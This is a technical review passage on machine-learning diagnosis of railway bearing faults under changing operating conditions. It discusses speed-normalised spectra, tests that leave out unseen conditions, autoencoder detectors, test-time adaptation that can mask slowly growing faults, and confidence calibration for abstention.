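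### What the scores of Rico and colleagues test

Rico and colleagues appear to sort each window by its identified speed and then rescale the strength of every frequency, using minimum and maximum values stored from the training set. Unlike conversion to an order spectrum, this does not move the peaks. A motor speed of 50 Hz would therefore have no stored values of its own, and its peaks would be at frequencies that the networks were not trained on.

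Their networks scored 97.67% on the 102 preliminary samples with single faults and 93.93% on the final set, which also contains compound faults. Sixteen of the 17 faults occur in six preliminary samples each, and the seventeenth, in the right axle box, doesn't occur. If the 97.67% is also an average over the 17 networks, always answering "normal" would score 94.5%. The networks would then have made about 40 mistakes in 1,734 decisions, compared with 96 for always answering "normal". That is a real improvement, but much smaller than it seems from the 97.67% alone.

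Of the 42 health states in the final set, 20 are combinations of faults that the training set lacks, such as a bowed rotor together with a missing gear tooth. The training data did include each of those faults, alone or in another combination. The final score therefore partly measures how well a model recognises new combinations of known faults, but only at known speeds.

Rico and colleagues did not test their networks without the speed scaling, so it is unclear how much the speed estimate helped. They did test versions that skipped the Fourier transform or used all 21 channels. The version without the transform, which took raw signals, scored 77.50% on the preliminary set, well below the score from always predicting "normal", so most of the measured gain came from using spectra.

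### From a wrong speed to a wrong diagnosis

An error in the estimated speed shifts every order, just as an outdated wheel diameter does:

order found = true order · (true speed / estimated speed)

For the outer ring of the Beijing axle box, with a true order of 8.07, the consequences depend on the size of the error.

| Error in the speed | Order found | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 4% too high, from ignoring slip | 7.76 | Outer ring, unless the program searches only a narrow band |
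| 26% too low | 10.93 | Inner ring |
| Twice the true speed | 4.04 | No match, so the fault may go unnoticed |

The roller slip that Chai and colleagues measured also lowers the order found, by up to 3%. Together, the two effects would move the outer-ring peak from 8.07 to about 7.5, and a program that searched within 3% of the calculated order would miss the peak.

Errors of a factor of two or three are a particular risk because spectra often contain peaks at multiples of the true frequency. The Beijing rig runs at 20, 40 and 60 Hz, so the second and third multiples of its lowest speed match its other two speeds. If a program used one of these multiples as the main peak, it would scale a slow recording as if it were a fast one.

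Alarm thresholds that follow the speed have the same weakness. In *Threshold adaptive intelligent health monitoring method for axle box bearings*, the researchers scale each indicator of bearing health by the speed so that one threshold suits all speeds. The earlier invented RMS values show how much error such a scheme can bear. A healthy bearing had an RMS of v², where v is the speed in thousands of revolutions per minute, and a faulty one 2v². A threshold halfway between them, at 1.5 times the square of the estimated speed, gives:

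- a false alarm on a healthy bearing if the estimate is more than 18% too low, since 1/√1.5 = 0.82
- a missed fault if the estimate is more than 15% too high, since √(2/1.5) = 1.15

Ignoring slip would do no harm here, but mistaking 20 Hz for 40 Hz would hide every fault. A developer can guard against large errors by estimating the speed from both the current and the gear mesh, and rejecting recordings where the two estimates do not match.

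### Testing when the conditions have no names

Without condition labels, a tester can't select a specific condition, such as 60 Hz and +10 kN, to withhold from training. Instead, testers usually withhold a group of recordings that probably differ in condition from the rest.

| Group by | What probably differs | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated speed | Speed | Errors in the estimate let some withheld speeds into the training data |
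| Route | Curves, gradients, track quality | Trains reach similar speeds on most routes |
| Date | Weather, wear, maintenance | Two neighbouring weeks may hardly differ |
| Vehicle | Bearings, wheels, sensors | All the recorded faults may come from a few vehicles |

Splitting the data by estimated speed comes closest to a true leave-one-condition-out test. A gap between the groups keeps most estimation errors from putting data in the wrong group, for example when training uses data below 45 km/h, testing uses data above 55 km/h and everything in between is discarded. Withholding whole vehicles also tests the model on bearings it has not seen in training.

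Groups can also be found automatically. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use k-means clustering, which assigns each sample to the nearest of K centres. They then repeatedly merge the smallest group into its nearest neighbour until every group reaches a minimum size. During training, they penalise the variance of the average error across groups. On one of their datasets, MetroPT-3, which comes from a metro train's air compressor, their full method explained 78% of the variation in the target quantity, compared with 71% for training on the original data with equal weights. The full method also adds synthetic data and gives samples different weights, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the groups.

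The features used for clustering determine what the groups represent. Clustering by vibration strength could put most damaged bearings in one group, and withholding that group from training would test the model on an unknown fault instead of an unknown condition. Estimated speed, motor current and air temperature are safer features because they reflect operating conditions more than the state of the bearings.

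Testers can then judge a classifier by its worst group. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) splits the validation data into two inferred environments, divides each by class, and chooses the model with the best accuracy in its worst group. For the 17 health states of the preliminary Beijing set, this would give 34 groups. Average accuracy is a poor substitute. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a test on photographs of celebrities in which several methods had to select models by average accuracy because their labelled validation groups were removed. Many of those that infer groups during training then did worse than plain pooled training.

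The worst of many small groups tends to score below the classifier's true accuracy by chance. If a classifier is right on 90% of windows in every condition, and a tester divides 500 independent windows into 20 groups of 25, the worst group will score about 78% on average. The tester should therefore find the worst group in one half of the recordings and measure that group's score in the other half.

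### What unlabelled data cannot teach

Grouping also matters for training, because many methods look for signs of a fault that stay reliable in every condition. The best known, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment (here, operating condition). Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no method can find such features from a mixture of unlabelled environments without further information or assumptions.

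Their proof starts from a small example, retold here with bearings. A classifier has two warning signs, a peak at the knock rate (A) and strong vibration (B). Each is sometimes wrong. In 10,000 windows from two equally common conditions, the counts are:

| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A is right** | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| **A is wrong** | 2,125 | 375 |

Two different worlds produce exactly this table:

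- A is right 75% of the time in both conditions, while B is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- B is right 85% of the time in both conditions, while A is right 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

A classifier for new conditions should rely on A in the first world and on B in the second. The mixed data are identical in both worlds, so no algorithm can use them to determine which world they came from, however many windows it gets. With condition labels, the developer can count how often each sign is right in each condition and keep the one whose accuracy doesn't change.

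Lin and colleagues tested the same problem with images of handwritten digits in two colours. The digit's shape was the stable sign in one dataset, and its colour was the stable sign in the other. In the test data, the unstable sign was right only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Accuracy, shape stable | Accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
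| EIIL, which infers environments | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the stable sign alone | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL first trains an ordinary classifier and infers the environments from its behaviour, assuming that it has relied on the unstable sign. EIIL did as well as IRM with labels when this assumption held, but far worse than pooled training when it was false.

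Other information can replace the labels. Lin and colleagues give their method an extra variable Z, such as the time or place of a measurement. A small network sorts the samples into groups according to Z, and training looks for the grouping that most exposes unstable features. Under the assumptions of their proof, the method finds the stable features if Z meets two requirements, and it fails if either is missing:

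- Once the stable features are known, Z adds nothing about the correct class.
- For every unstable feature, some grouping by Z makes its unreliability visible.

The first requirement rules out several records a railway already has. For example, the distance since a bearing's last overhaul directly helps predict damage. So does the vehicle number, if all the recorded faults come from two vehicles. Estimated speed is a better choice, unless drivers slow down trains with suspected faults. Lin and colleagues found a milder version of the problem on satellite data. Their method classified land cover on an unseen continent with 66.1% accuracy when Z was the location and 62.5% when Z was the climate, which itself helps predict land cover. Pooled training reached 58.3%.

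The proof allows methods without labels to succeed on particular data, but their success depends on assumptions that may suit one dataset and fail on another. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) reports that environments found without annotation worked about as well as human labels on the benchmark of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. That benchmark is a weak test of the discovered environments, however, because pooled training, which uses no environments, already matched the specialised methods there.

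Labels are not always enough either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that the stable features cannot be recovered if the environments vary too little. The differences between environments have to expose every unstable feature. The preliminary training set of the Beijing challenge has perfect labels but only one lateral load, so it cannot show which signs of a fault depend on that load.

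### Auditing a test set with a few labels

Labeling the operating condition of a few test recordings afterwards can show whether a classifier with good average accuracy does poorly in some conditions. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 test recordings. Each recording has a fault label, but nobody noted how full the train was. The operator is willing to look up the passenger count for 40 recordings.

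Choosing the 40 at random would be wasteful, because only about four of them would be wrong answers. It is better to draw 20 from the wrong answers and 20 from the right ones, each from a different journey:

| Classifier's answer | Recordings | Looked up | Full trains among them | Estimated full trains in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 20 | 2 | 90 |
| Wrong | 100 | 20 | 12 | 60 |

An estimated 150 recordings come from full trains, and the classifier is right on 90 of them (60%). It is right on 810 of the other 850 (95%). If crowding had nothing to do with the errors, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

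The problem is therefore almost certainly real, but the 60% estimate is rough. It would be 43% if the 20 right answers had included one full train instead of two, and 69% if they had included three. The operator could get a more precise estimate by looking up more of the right answers.

Recordings from service usually have no fault labels, so an operator can't tell which diagnoses are correct. A random sample can still reveal operating conditions that are missing from the training data. If none of 40 randomly chosen recordings comes from a full train, full trains could still make up as much as 7% of all recordings, at 95% confidence.

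## Detectors trained on healthy data and updated in service

Recordings from trains in service rarely have fault labels, and nearly all of them come from healthy parts. An operator can still use them to train a detector, which learns what healthy signals look like and raises an alarm when a new signal differs. But an operating condition missing from the training data also changes the signal, which can cause false alarms. Updating the detector in service can remove these false alarms, though it may also learn to treat a growing fault as normal.

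### How a detector works without fault data

Common remedies for rare faults, such as SMOTE, generate more fault examples from the few that exist. Aimiyekagbon and colleagues point out that these methods don't help an operator who has only healthy recordings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *TPA-AD* that many abnormal states of axle-box bearings fit no predefined category, so a classifier with a fixed list of faults would have to put them in a wrong one.

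The usual detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. It is trained only on healthy recordings, so it learns to rebuild healthy signals accurately. Its error should be larger when the signal contains the knocks of a damaged bearing.

Aimiyekagbon and colleagues feed all 21 channels of the Beijing rig into an autoencoder that compresses them to eight numbers. The error at time i is the average squared difference between the input x and the rebuilt signal x̂:

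e_i = (1/21) · Σ_j (x_ij − x̂_ij)²

A reading counts as abnormal if its error exceeds the threshold

T = μ + 3σ,

where μ is the mean of the error on healthy data and σ is its standard deviation. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% of healthy readings would still exceed T, or some 86 readings per second at 64 kHz. The researchers therefore add another rule, which flags a recording only if more than half of its readings are abnormal. Whatever the distribution, at most 10% of the values in a dataset can lie three standard deviations or more above its mean, so the training recording cannot trigger this alarm.

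Autoencoders can also miss faults. Bouketta and colleagues warn that a network may accurately rebuild a faulty signal that shares basic features with healthy ones.

### Why an unseen condition triggers the alarm

In the earlier example with invented RMS values, a healthy bearing had an RMS of 0.36 at 600 rpm and 1.00 at 1,000 rpm, and a faulty one had 0.72 at 600 rpm. A detector trained only on healthy data at 600 rpm would treat values near 0.36 as normal. The fault raises the value by 0.36, but the higher speed raises it by 0.64, so the detector would flag the healthy bearing at 1,000 rpm more strongly than the faulty one at 600 rpm.

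Adding healthy data from 1,000 rpm stops the false alarms but can make the detector miss faults. If it now accepts everything between 0.36 and 1.00, it also accepts the faulty bearing's 0.72. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Unified health domain relation learning for train transmission systems fault detection*, attribute the poor results of ordinary autoencoders on train data to this kind of loose boundary.

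Alarms can have harmless causes other than speed. On the MONOCAB monorail, Aimiyekagbon and colleagues trained a detector on vibration recorded while a sliding weight was balancing the vehicle. It detected most periods when the balancing system was inactive, but could not distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a failure. The track can also cause alarms. Bouketta and colleagues describe an autoencoder that used axle-box vibration to find rail dents only 0.03 millimetres deep. A bearing detector that uses the same sensor could wrongly report such a dent as bearing damage.

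Train doors are an easier case, because they normally open only when the train stands still. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) treats each opening and closing as one unit and checks whether the door's position, current and voltage match its "closed" and "locked" signals. On data from a passenger train in commercial service, the detector had a recall of 93.8% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and 97.3% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 16% of the test cycles were abnormal. If only 1% of cycles were abnormal, about a third of the alarms would be false.

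### One detector for each motor speed

Aimiyekagbon and colleagues avoided testing at unfamiliar speeds by training a separate autoencoder for each motor speed on the Beijing rig, each on a single healthy recording with a lateral load of −10 kN. The test recordings covered all three lateral loads, so each autoencoder was often tested at a load it had not been trained on. The reported percentages correspond to the following counts.

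| Motor speed | Faulty recordings found | Recall | False alarms | Accuracy | Correct "healthy" results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Hz | 45 of 48 | 93.8% | 0 of 2 | 94.0% | 2 of 5 |
| 40 Hz | 45 of 48 | 93.8% | 0 of 2 | 94.0% | 2 of 5 |
| 60 Hz | 35 of 48 | 72.9% | 0 of 2 | 74.0% | 2 of 15 |

Finding 45 of 48 faulty recordings after training on one healthy recording is a good result. Accuracy is less informative, because a rule that always answered "faulty" would reach 96%. The detectors' balanced accuracy is about 97% at the two lower speeds and 86% at 60 Hz, compared with 50% for that rule.

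The false-alarm rate is almost unknown because each test set contains only two healthy recordings. A detector that raised false alarms on 39% of healthy recordings would still have a 5% chance of raising none in six independent ones. Only the healthy recordings can show whether a new lateral load causes false alarms.

A train would need many such detectors, because its speed varies continuously. Engineers would have to divide the speed range into bands, collect healthy data in each, and decide what to do when the train accelerates from one band to the next.

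### One boundary for many conditions

Chen and colleagues instead trained one detector on healthy data from all operating conditions, without any faults from the train system they were testing. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect substitutes for the missing faults. They used 48 fault states from other machines and created artificial ones by pushing healthy samples just outside the healthy range.
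2. Train the network with a triplet loss that pulls together healthy samples from different conditions, such as 20 and 60 Hz, and pushes the substitute faults away.
3. Train a second network to score how well two samples match, from 0 to 1.
4. In use, compare each new sample with stored healthy ones and raise an alarm if the score is below 0.95.

On the Beijing data, accuracy for single faults was between 86.91% and 97.41% in most of the nine conditions. At 20 Hz without lateral load, it fell to about 27% for a short circuit in the motor and to 66.4% for an inner-ring fault in the axle box. The detector apparently used only vibration, although this short circuit is easier to detect in the motor current. The windows also lasted only 32 milliseconds, so many may have contained no strong knock from the inner ring.

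The training data included healthy samples from all nine conditions, so these scores do not show how the method handles an unseen condition. Chen and colleagues also tested it on an axle-box rig where the healthy and faulty recordings came from different conditions, and it averaged 90.03% accuracy on single faults. But every faulty bearing was a different model from the healthy one, and most fault tests used a shaker that was off in the healthy tests. A detector that raised an alarm at any unfamiliar bearing or vibration would also have found these faults. A fairer test would include healthy bearings of the other models with the shaker on.

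Wang and colleagues also create artificial anomalies by altering windows of healthy axle-box data until the autoencoder's error reaches the upper end of the range for real healthy windows. They train a network to separate the altered windows from the originals, and the detector then scores a new window by its distance from the nearest healthy ones. This sharpens the boundary around known conditions, but healthy windows from a new speed may also fall just outside it.

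### Thresholds that follow the speed

*Threshold Adaptive Intelligent Health Monitoring Method for Axle Box Bearings* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which uses the speed-scaled alarm thresholds described earlier, also feeds the scaled indicators into an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual points are separated from the rest after fewer splits than ordinary ones, so the algorithm uses the number of splits to give each measurement an anomaly score between 0 and 1.

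In tests on a railway line, the method found bearing faults more than ten days before a trackside acoustic system did. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a score from a laboratory rig, although setting a low threshold can easily give a long lead time but also causes more false alarms. Adjusting for speed does not remove the effects of load and track from the signal.

### How updating can hide a fault

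Test-time adaptation updates a model during use with the unlabelled data it receives, whereas domain adaptation usually happens once, before use. Continued updating suits a train whose routes, passengers and weather keep changing, but the new data may contain faults that nobody has noticed.

Suppose a detector compares the vibration x of a bearing each day with a running average m of earlier days, and then updates the average:

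m_today = m_yesterday + a · (x_today − m_yesterday)

With a = 0.1, the average moves a tenth of the way towards each new value. Let the healthy vibration be 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a deviation of more than 0.15 triggers an alarm. Ignoring daily noise, the updated average and a fixed average of 1.00 give these results:

| What happens | Fixed average | Updated average |
|---|---|---|
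| A growing defect adds 0.01 a day | Alarm from day 16 | No alarm, even after the vibration has doubled |
| The train moves to a rougher line, which adds 0.30 at once | Alarm every day | Alarm for seven days, then none |
| A sudden defect adds 0.30 at once | Alarm every day | Alarm for seven days, then none |

If the vibration grows by g per day, the gap between it and the updated average settles at g/a. For the growing defect, this gap is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.10, which stays below the alarm limit. Lowering a would expose the defect but prolong the false alarms on the rougher line.

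Updating only on days without an alarm does not solve the problem. The growing defect never triggers an alarm, so all its values still enter the average. On the rougher line, every day triggers an alarm, so the detector would never adapt. The detector also cannot distinguish the rougher line from the sudden defect using the numbers alone, so it needs other information.

### Correcting only for the operating condition

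Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, use the machine's settings as that other information. They separate control variables w, which describe how someone is running the machine, from sensor measurements x, which show how it responds. On a train, w could include the speed and the requested torque, and x could include vibration and bearing temperature. Their method, called TARD, works as follows:

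1. Train an autoencoder on plentiful healthy data from one machine or condition. It receives both w and x but rebuilds only x, so a change of settings does not count directly as an error.
2. Freeze the autoencoder.
3. Train a small correction module on a few healthy samples from the new machine or condition. It receives only w and predicts how far the autoencoder's output will be off.
4. In use, add this correction to the autoencoder's output. The module also keeps adjusting to the average and spread of w in each new batch of data.
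5. Divide the remaining error of each sensor by that sensor's typical value, and add the average over all sensors to the largest single error. Smooth this score over time and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold based on the healthy samples from step 3.

For example, the autoencoder may predict a bearing temperature of 60 °C when the actual value on a hilly route is 68 °C. The module learns to add 8 °C when the speed and torque are typical of that route. If the bearing later reaches 85 °C at the same speed and torque, the module still adds 8 °C because it does not receive the bearing temperature. The detector is then left with an unexplained error of 17 °C.

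Sun and Fink tested TARD on industrial facilities that pump mixtures of air, water and oil, not on trains. The table shows F1 scores for one of these facilities. AdaBN recalculates the averages and spreads inside a network from each new batch, including the sensor data. MMD matches features between the old and new conditions.

| Fault | No adaptation | AdaBN | MMD | Sun and Fink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
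| Air leakage | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Air blockage | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Updating can make a detector worse. For air leakage, AdaBN lowered the F1 score from 0.62 to 0.36, while the accuracy stayed at 81%. If both scores were computed on the same samples, the detector with AdaBN found only about a third as many faulty samples as the one without adaptation, but it also raised fewer false alarms, which kept the accuracy unchanged.

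TARD's protection depends on separating the variables correctly. For example, motor current rises both when the train climbs and when a damaged gearbox is harder to turn. If an engineer listed it as a control variable, the module could correct for the fault and hide it. The method also needs condition labels in service, and the samples in step 3 have to be healthy, because a defect already present would become part of the baseline.

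Even with these safeguards, TARD's results were uneven. On another facility, its F1 score for a blocked air line was 0.70, up from 0.43 without adaptation, but its accuracy was only 62%. Sun and Fink set the alarm sensitivity by hand, and they suggest retraining the module when a large shift occurs rather than adapting to every batch in the same way.

### Updating while the speed changes

A fault classifier can also update itself by treating its own predictions as correct labels, but its wrong predictions then become training data. In *Asymmetric Adaptation-based Real-time Fault Diagnosis Under Transitional Operating Conditions*, Zhao, Liu and He (2026) measured how much this harms diagnosis, using a laboratory gearbox. They trained a classifier at steady speeds of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 rpm, then tested it on a data stream in which the speed fell from 2,000 to 1,500 rpm while a fault appeared,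 disappeared and returned. A second experiment changed the load at a constant speed.

| Method | Changing load | Changing speed |
|---|---|---|
| No updating | 88.86% | 71.69% |
| Learning from its own answers | 77.68% | 45.40% |
| Method of Zhao and colleagues | 92.72% | 80.71% |

When speed varied, updating the detector on its own predictions gave much worse results than not updating it. For a cracked tooth, accuracy fell from 71.19% to 30.12%.

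The method of Zhao and colleagues takes its labels from stored examples instead. For each class k, such as healthy or cracked, it averages the features of labelled training windows into a reference point. It then measures the similarity s_k between a new window and each reference point and converts the similarities into probabilities:

q_k = exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

The constant τ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the closest class. Minimising −Σ q_k · log p_k then moves the classifier's probabilities p_k towards q_k. The feature extractor learns more slowly than the classifier, and the program regularly recalculates the reference points from the stored windows. These windows keep their correct labels regardless of errors in the stream.

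This protection needs labelled windows of every fault, which a railway with only healthy recordings does not have. The steady speeds in the test were also in the training data, so the only new condition was the transition between them.

### Updating on selected windows

*Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a more selective method that also starts from labelled faults. Its adversarial training uses an opponent network that estimates the motor's torque. Some torque information remains in the features, and the method uses it to choose which windows to learn from.

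In use, one copy of the trained network stays frozen and another, the "student", learns. For each batch of windows, the method follows these steps:

1. The student gives its diagnosis before any update.
2. The frozen copy gives its own diagnosis and confidence, and its opponent network gives a number related to the torque.
3. The program compares that number with its average over the previous 50 windows.
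4. The student learns the frozen copy's diagnosis only if the difference is below 0.05 and the confidence is above 90%. Otherwise, the window does not affect the student.

A sudden jump in the torque-related number often accompanies a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers confirmed that the frozen copy's accuracy generally fell as the difference grew. They also measured the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For example, a network that is 90% confident about a group of windows but right on only 70% of them has a gap of 20 points. The gearbox results show what each part adds:

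| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 77.9% | 21.0% |
| Trained against the torque opponent, no updating | 86.8% | 9.5% |
| Updating on confident windows | 90.3% | 4.4% |
| Updating on windows close to the recent average | 91.0% | 3.7% |
| Updating with both filters | 91.8% | 4.4% |

Training before use produced almost nine of the 13.9 points gained, and updating in service added the other five. On a motor dataset, the full method reached 90.7%, compared with 81.0% for a fixed network trained differently.

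Results were weaker than average in some new conditions. The gearbox stream started with healthy data at 20 N·m, above the training range of 0 to 15 N·m, and accuracy there was 89.1%. The fault had not yet started, so the other 10.9% were false alarms, compared with 26.5% for the fixed comparison network. The motor's training data went up to 30 N·m. At 40 N·m, with an unbalanced supply voltage as the fault, accuracy was only 71.8% and the calibration error was 22.8%. Every competing method scored below 50% in that case.

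Speed stayed constant in all these tests, so the results don't cover changes in speed. Every fault in the stream was also in the training data. Liu and colleagues leave recognizing unknown faults to future work.

### Learning from one season after another

Updating a network with labelled data avoids mistaking a fault for a new condition, but can make the network forget earlier conditions. Risca, Lourenço and Marreiros (2025), in *Boosting-inspired online learning with transfer for railway maintenance*, studied this problem with simulated trains passing an accelerometer and a strain gauge on the track. The wheels were healthy, flat in one place or worn into a polygon. The data came in ten successive domains that imitated seasons, such as a summer with fast, full trains and a winter with slow, partly empty ones.

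For each season, the program adds a small neural network and trains it on the new data together with stored data from earlier seasons, up to five seasons in total. It favours the seasons with the highest error. For a given season, it averages the outputs of the networks trained on that season. After all ten seasons, average accuracy was 93%, compared with 54% for a model trained only on the current data. Accuracy on earlier seasons hardly fell as new ones arrived.

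The isolated model is a weak baseline because it ignores all past data. The more useful finding is that replaying data from five seasons was almost as accurate as replaying all ten, which gave 95%, and needed less training. But accuracy depended strongly on the number of seasons replayed, with 78% for three and 83% for eight. Average accuracy immediately after training on a new season was only 73%, so much of the final accuracy came from returning to old seasons later.

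In the simulation, healthy trains had six different load arrangements, but trains with damaged wheels were always fully loaded. This makes the task easier because a network could learn that a partly empty train has healthy wheels. On a real railway, someone would also have to inspect wheels every season to provide the labels.

### Faults that grow over weeks

None of these updating methods has been tested on a fault that develops as slowly as real bearing damage. In the tests by Liu and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, faults appear abruptly. Sun and Fink used some faults that gradually worsened, but in the facility for which they list the times, none of these lasted longer than about two and a half hours.

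The 50 windows in Liu and colleagues' method overlap so much that they span only 0.14 seconds of signal. A defect that grows over weeks hardly changes the signal in that time, so the comparison with the recent average can't expose it. The frozen copy gives better protection because its labels don't drift. But if it confidently labels early damage as healthy under a new operating condition, the student learns the same mistake.

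Treating every slow change as a new condition is especially risky on a railway. Some faults, including progressive wheel wear and clogged air filters, show up only as a long-term trend, with no single abnormal measurement (Bouketta et al.). An operator could keep a fixed detector running next to the updated one and have staff inspect the part when the two give different results. In the earlier example, this would reveal the growing defect on day 16, but it would also lead to an unnecessary inspection on the rougher line.

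Comparing bearings on the same train could avoid some of those inspections, because a rougher line, a full train or cold weather affects all the axle boxes, whereas a defect usually affects one. The comparison should use bearings on the same side, because curves load the two sides differently, and should account for recent wheel or bearing replacements. The studies of updating described here did not test this comparison.

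## Confidence and abstention in unfamiliar conditions

A classifier that fails in a new operating condition does less harm if the system withholds its diagnosis and passes the case to a person. This is called abstention, and it requires a way to tell which diagnoses are probably wrong. Most systems use the classifier's own confidence, but in an unseen condition that confidence can be highest where the diagnosis is wrong.

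### From scores to confidence

A neural classifier calculates one score z_k for each class k. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With the temperature T at its usual value of 1, scores of 3 for an outer-ring fault, 1 for an inner-ring fault and 0 for a healthy bearing become 84%, 11% and 4%. The largest value, 84%, is the confidence. The three values always add up to 100%, so nothing is left for a condition outside these classes.

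In a well-calibrated classifier, confidence matches accuracy. To calculate the calibration error mentioned earlier, whose full name is expected calibration error (ECE), Liu and colleagues sort the windows into ten equal ranges of confidence:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

n_m is the number of windows in range m, and N is the total. Suppose 100 windows have an average confidence of 95% and 80 correct answers, and another 100 have an average confidence of 65% and 65 correct answers. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 0, so the ECE is 7.5 points. A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. If four classes are equally common, a rule that always gives each class 25% has an ECE of zero but cannot tell the classes apart.

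Neural networks are often overconfident. *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) describes temperature scaling, a simple correction that can lower the expected calibration error (ECE) without changing the accuracy. The developer chooses the temperature T so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled validation windows. If those windows come only from known conditions, the correction may not hold in unfamiliar ones.

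### Why confidence stays high at a new speed

The earlier example with invented RMS values had a threshold of 0.68, learned at 600 and 800 rpm. Suppose a logistic regression turns the distance from that threshold into a probability:

p(faulty) = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 · (RMS − 0.68)))

A faulty bearing at 600 rpm has an RMS of 0.72 and is correctly given a fault probability of 88%. A healthy bearing at 1,000 rpm is wrongly given a fault probability above 99.9999%, because the higher speed raises its RMS to 1.00, far above the threshold, and the formula's fault probability increases with distance above the threshold. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would lower this probability only to 99.97%.

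Liu and colleagues measured the same effect on a motor with an unbalanced supply voltage. A fixed network trained at torques from 0 to 30 N·m classified every window correctly at 15 N·m, with an ECE of zero. At 40 N·m, its accuracy was 37.1% and its ECE was 54.5 points. If all of that error came from overconfidence, the network's average confidence was about 92%.

Hamzi and Owhadi (2026), in *Stochastic Kernel Mode Decomposition*, found severe overconfidence when they trained models on Paderborn bearings at 1,500 rpm and tested them at 900 rpm. They used the log loss, the average of −ln p for the true class, which rises steeply with confident errors. Giving each of the three classes a probability of one third yields a loss of 1.099, and every trained model they compared did worse than that at the unseen speed. One had a loss of about 10.35, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.003%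 for the correct class.

Resampling the signal by measured shaft angle, changing the features and recalibrating the probabilities cut the loss to 1.086. A random forest using the order spectrum had a loss of 0.967. The changes removed most of the overconfidence, but the probabilities were still little better than a uniform guess.

### The risk–coverage curve

A system that abstains needs confidence scores that rank its answers correctly, even if the scores are inaccurate as percentages. Researchers test this ranking by sorting the test windows from most to least confident and accepting only the top part. Coverage is the share of windows accepted, and risk is the error rate among them.

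Suppose a classifier is right on six of ten windows in a known condition and six of ten in a new one. Its errors are at positions 5, 8, 9 and 10 of the confidence ranking in the known condition, and at positions 1, 4, 6 and 9 in the new one.

| Coverage | Risk, known condition | Risk, new condition |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 40% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 17% | 50% |
| 80% | 25% | 38% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

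Abstaining on the least confident 60% of windows removes every error in the known condition, but in the new one it raises the error rate among the remaining windows from 40% to 50%. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarises the confidence ranking as the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is 0.15 in the known condition and 0.49 in the new one. With two classes, temperature scaling changes the confidences but not their order, so the curve stays the same.

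### Confidence on the JNU data

Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues drew these curves for their JNU test with 1,000 rpm held out, in which the ensemble of three models was right on only 40.64% of windows. They ranked the windows by four measures taken from the ensemble. Maximum confidence is the largest averaged probability, and the margin is its lead over the second largest. Disagreement is the share of the three models whose own diagnosis differs from the ensemble's. Predictive entropy covers all K classes:

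H = −Σ_k p_k · log p_k / log K

Normalized entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally probable. The probabilities (0.50, 0.25, 0.20, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125) have the same maximum and the same margin between the top two classes, but their normalized entropies are 0.840 and 0.875.

| Ranking | Accuracy, all windows | Accuracy, more confident half | AURC |
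|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 40.64% | 55.82% | 0.392 |
| Maximum confidence | 40.64% | 53.40% | 0.405 |
| Margin | 40.64% | 50.32% | 0.422 |
| Disagreement | 40.64% | 52.09% | 0.445 |
| Logistic regression's own confidence | 57.91% | 57.49% | 0.377 |

The ensemble's ranking is better than a random order, which would give an AURC of about 0.59. But even with the best of the four measures, 44% of the accepted answers are still wrong after the ensemble refuses half of the windows. Logistic regression alone has the lowest AURC, mainly because it makes fewer errors overall. Its accuracy falls slightly when it refuses the half of the windows it is less confident about.

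A stricter entropy threshold helps only up to a point. In the tenth of windows with the lowest entropy, 15.5% of the answers were wrong. The error rate peaked at 84.5% in the fifth tenth and stayed between 71% and 78% in the half with the highest entropy.

Errors were more common when the models disagreed, even when entropy was low. In the low-entropy half, the error rate was 28.2% where all three models agreed and 63.7% where they did not. Accepting only windows with low entropy and full agreement would cover just 27.5% of windows, and a lower entropy threshold does almost as well without the agreement rule. The best combination of entropy and agreement, chosen using the test errors, improved the AURC by less than 0.0001. All these figures come from four recordings in one test at one speed.

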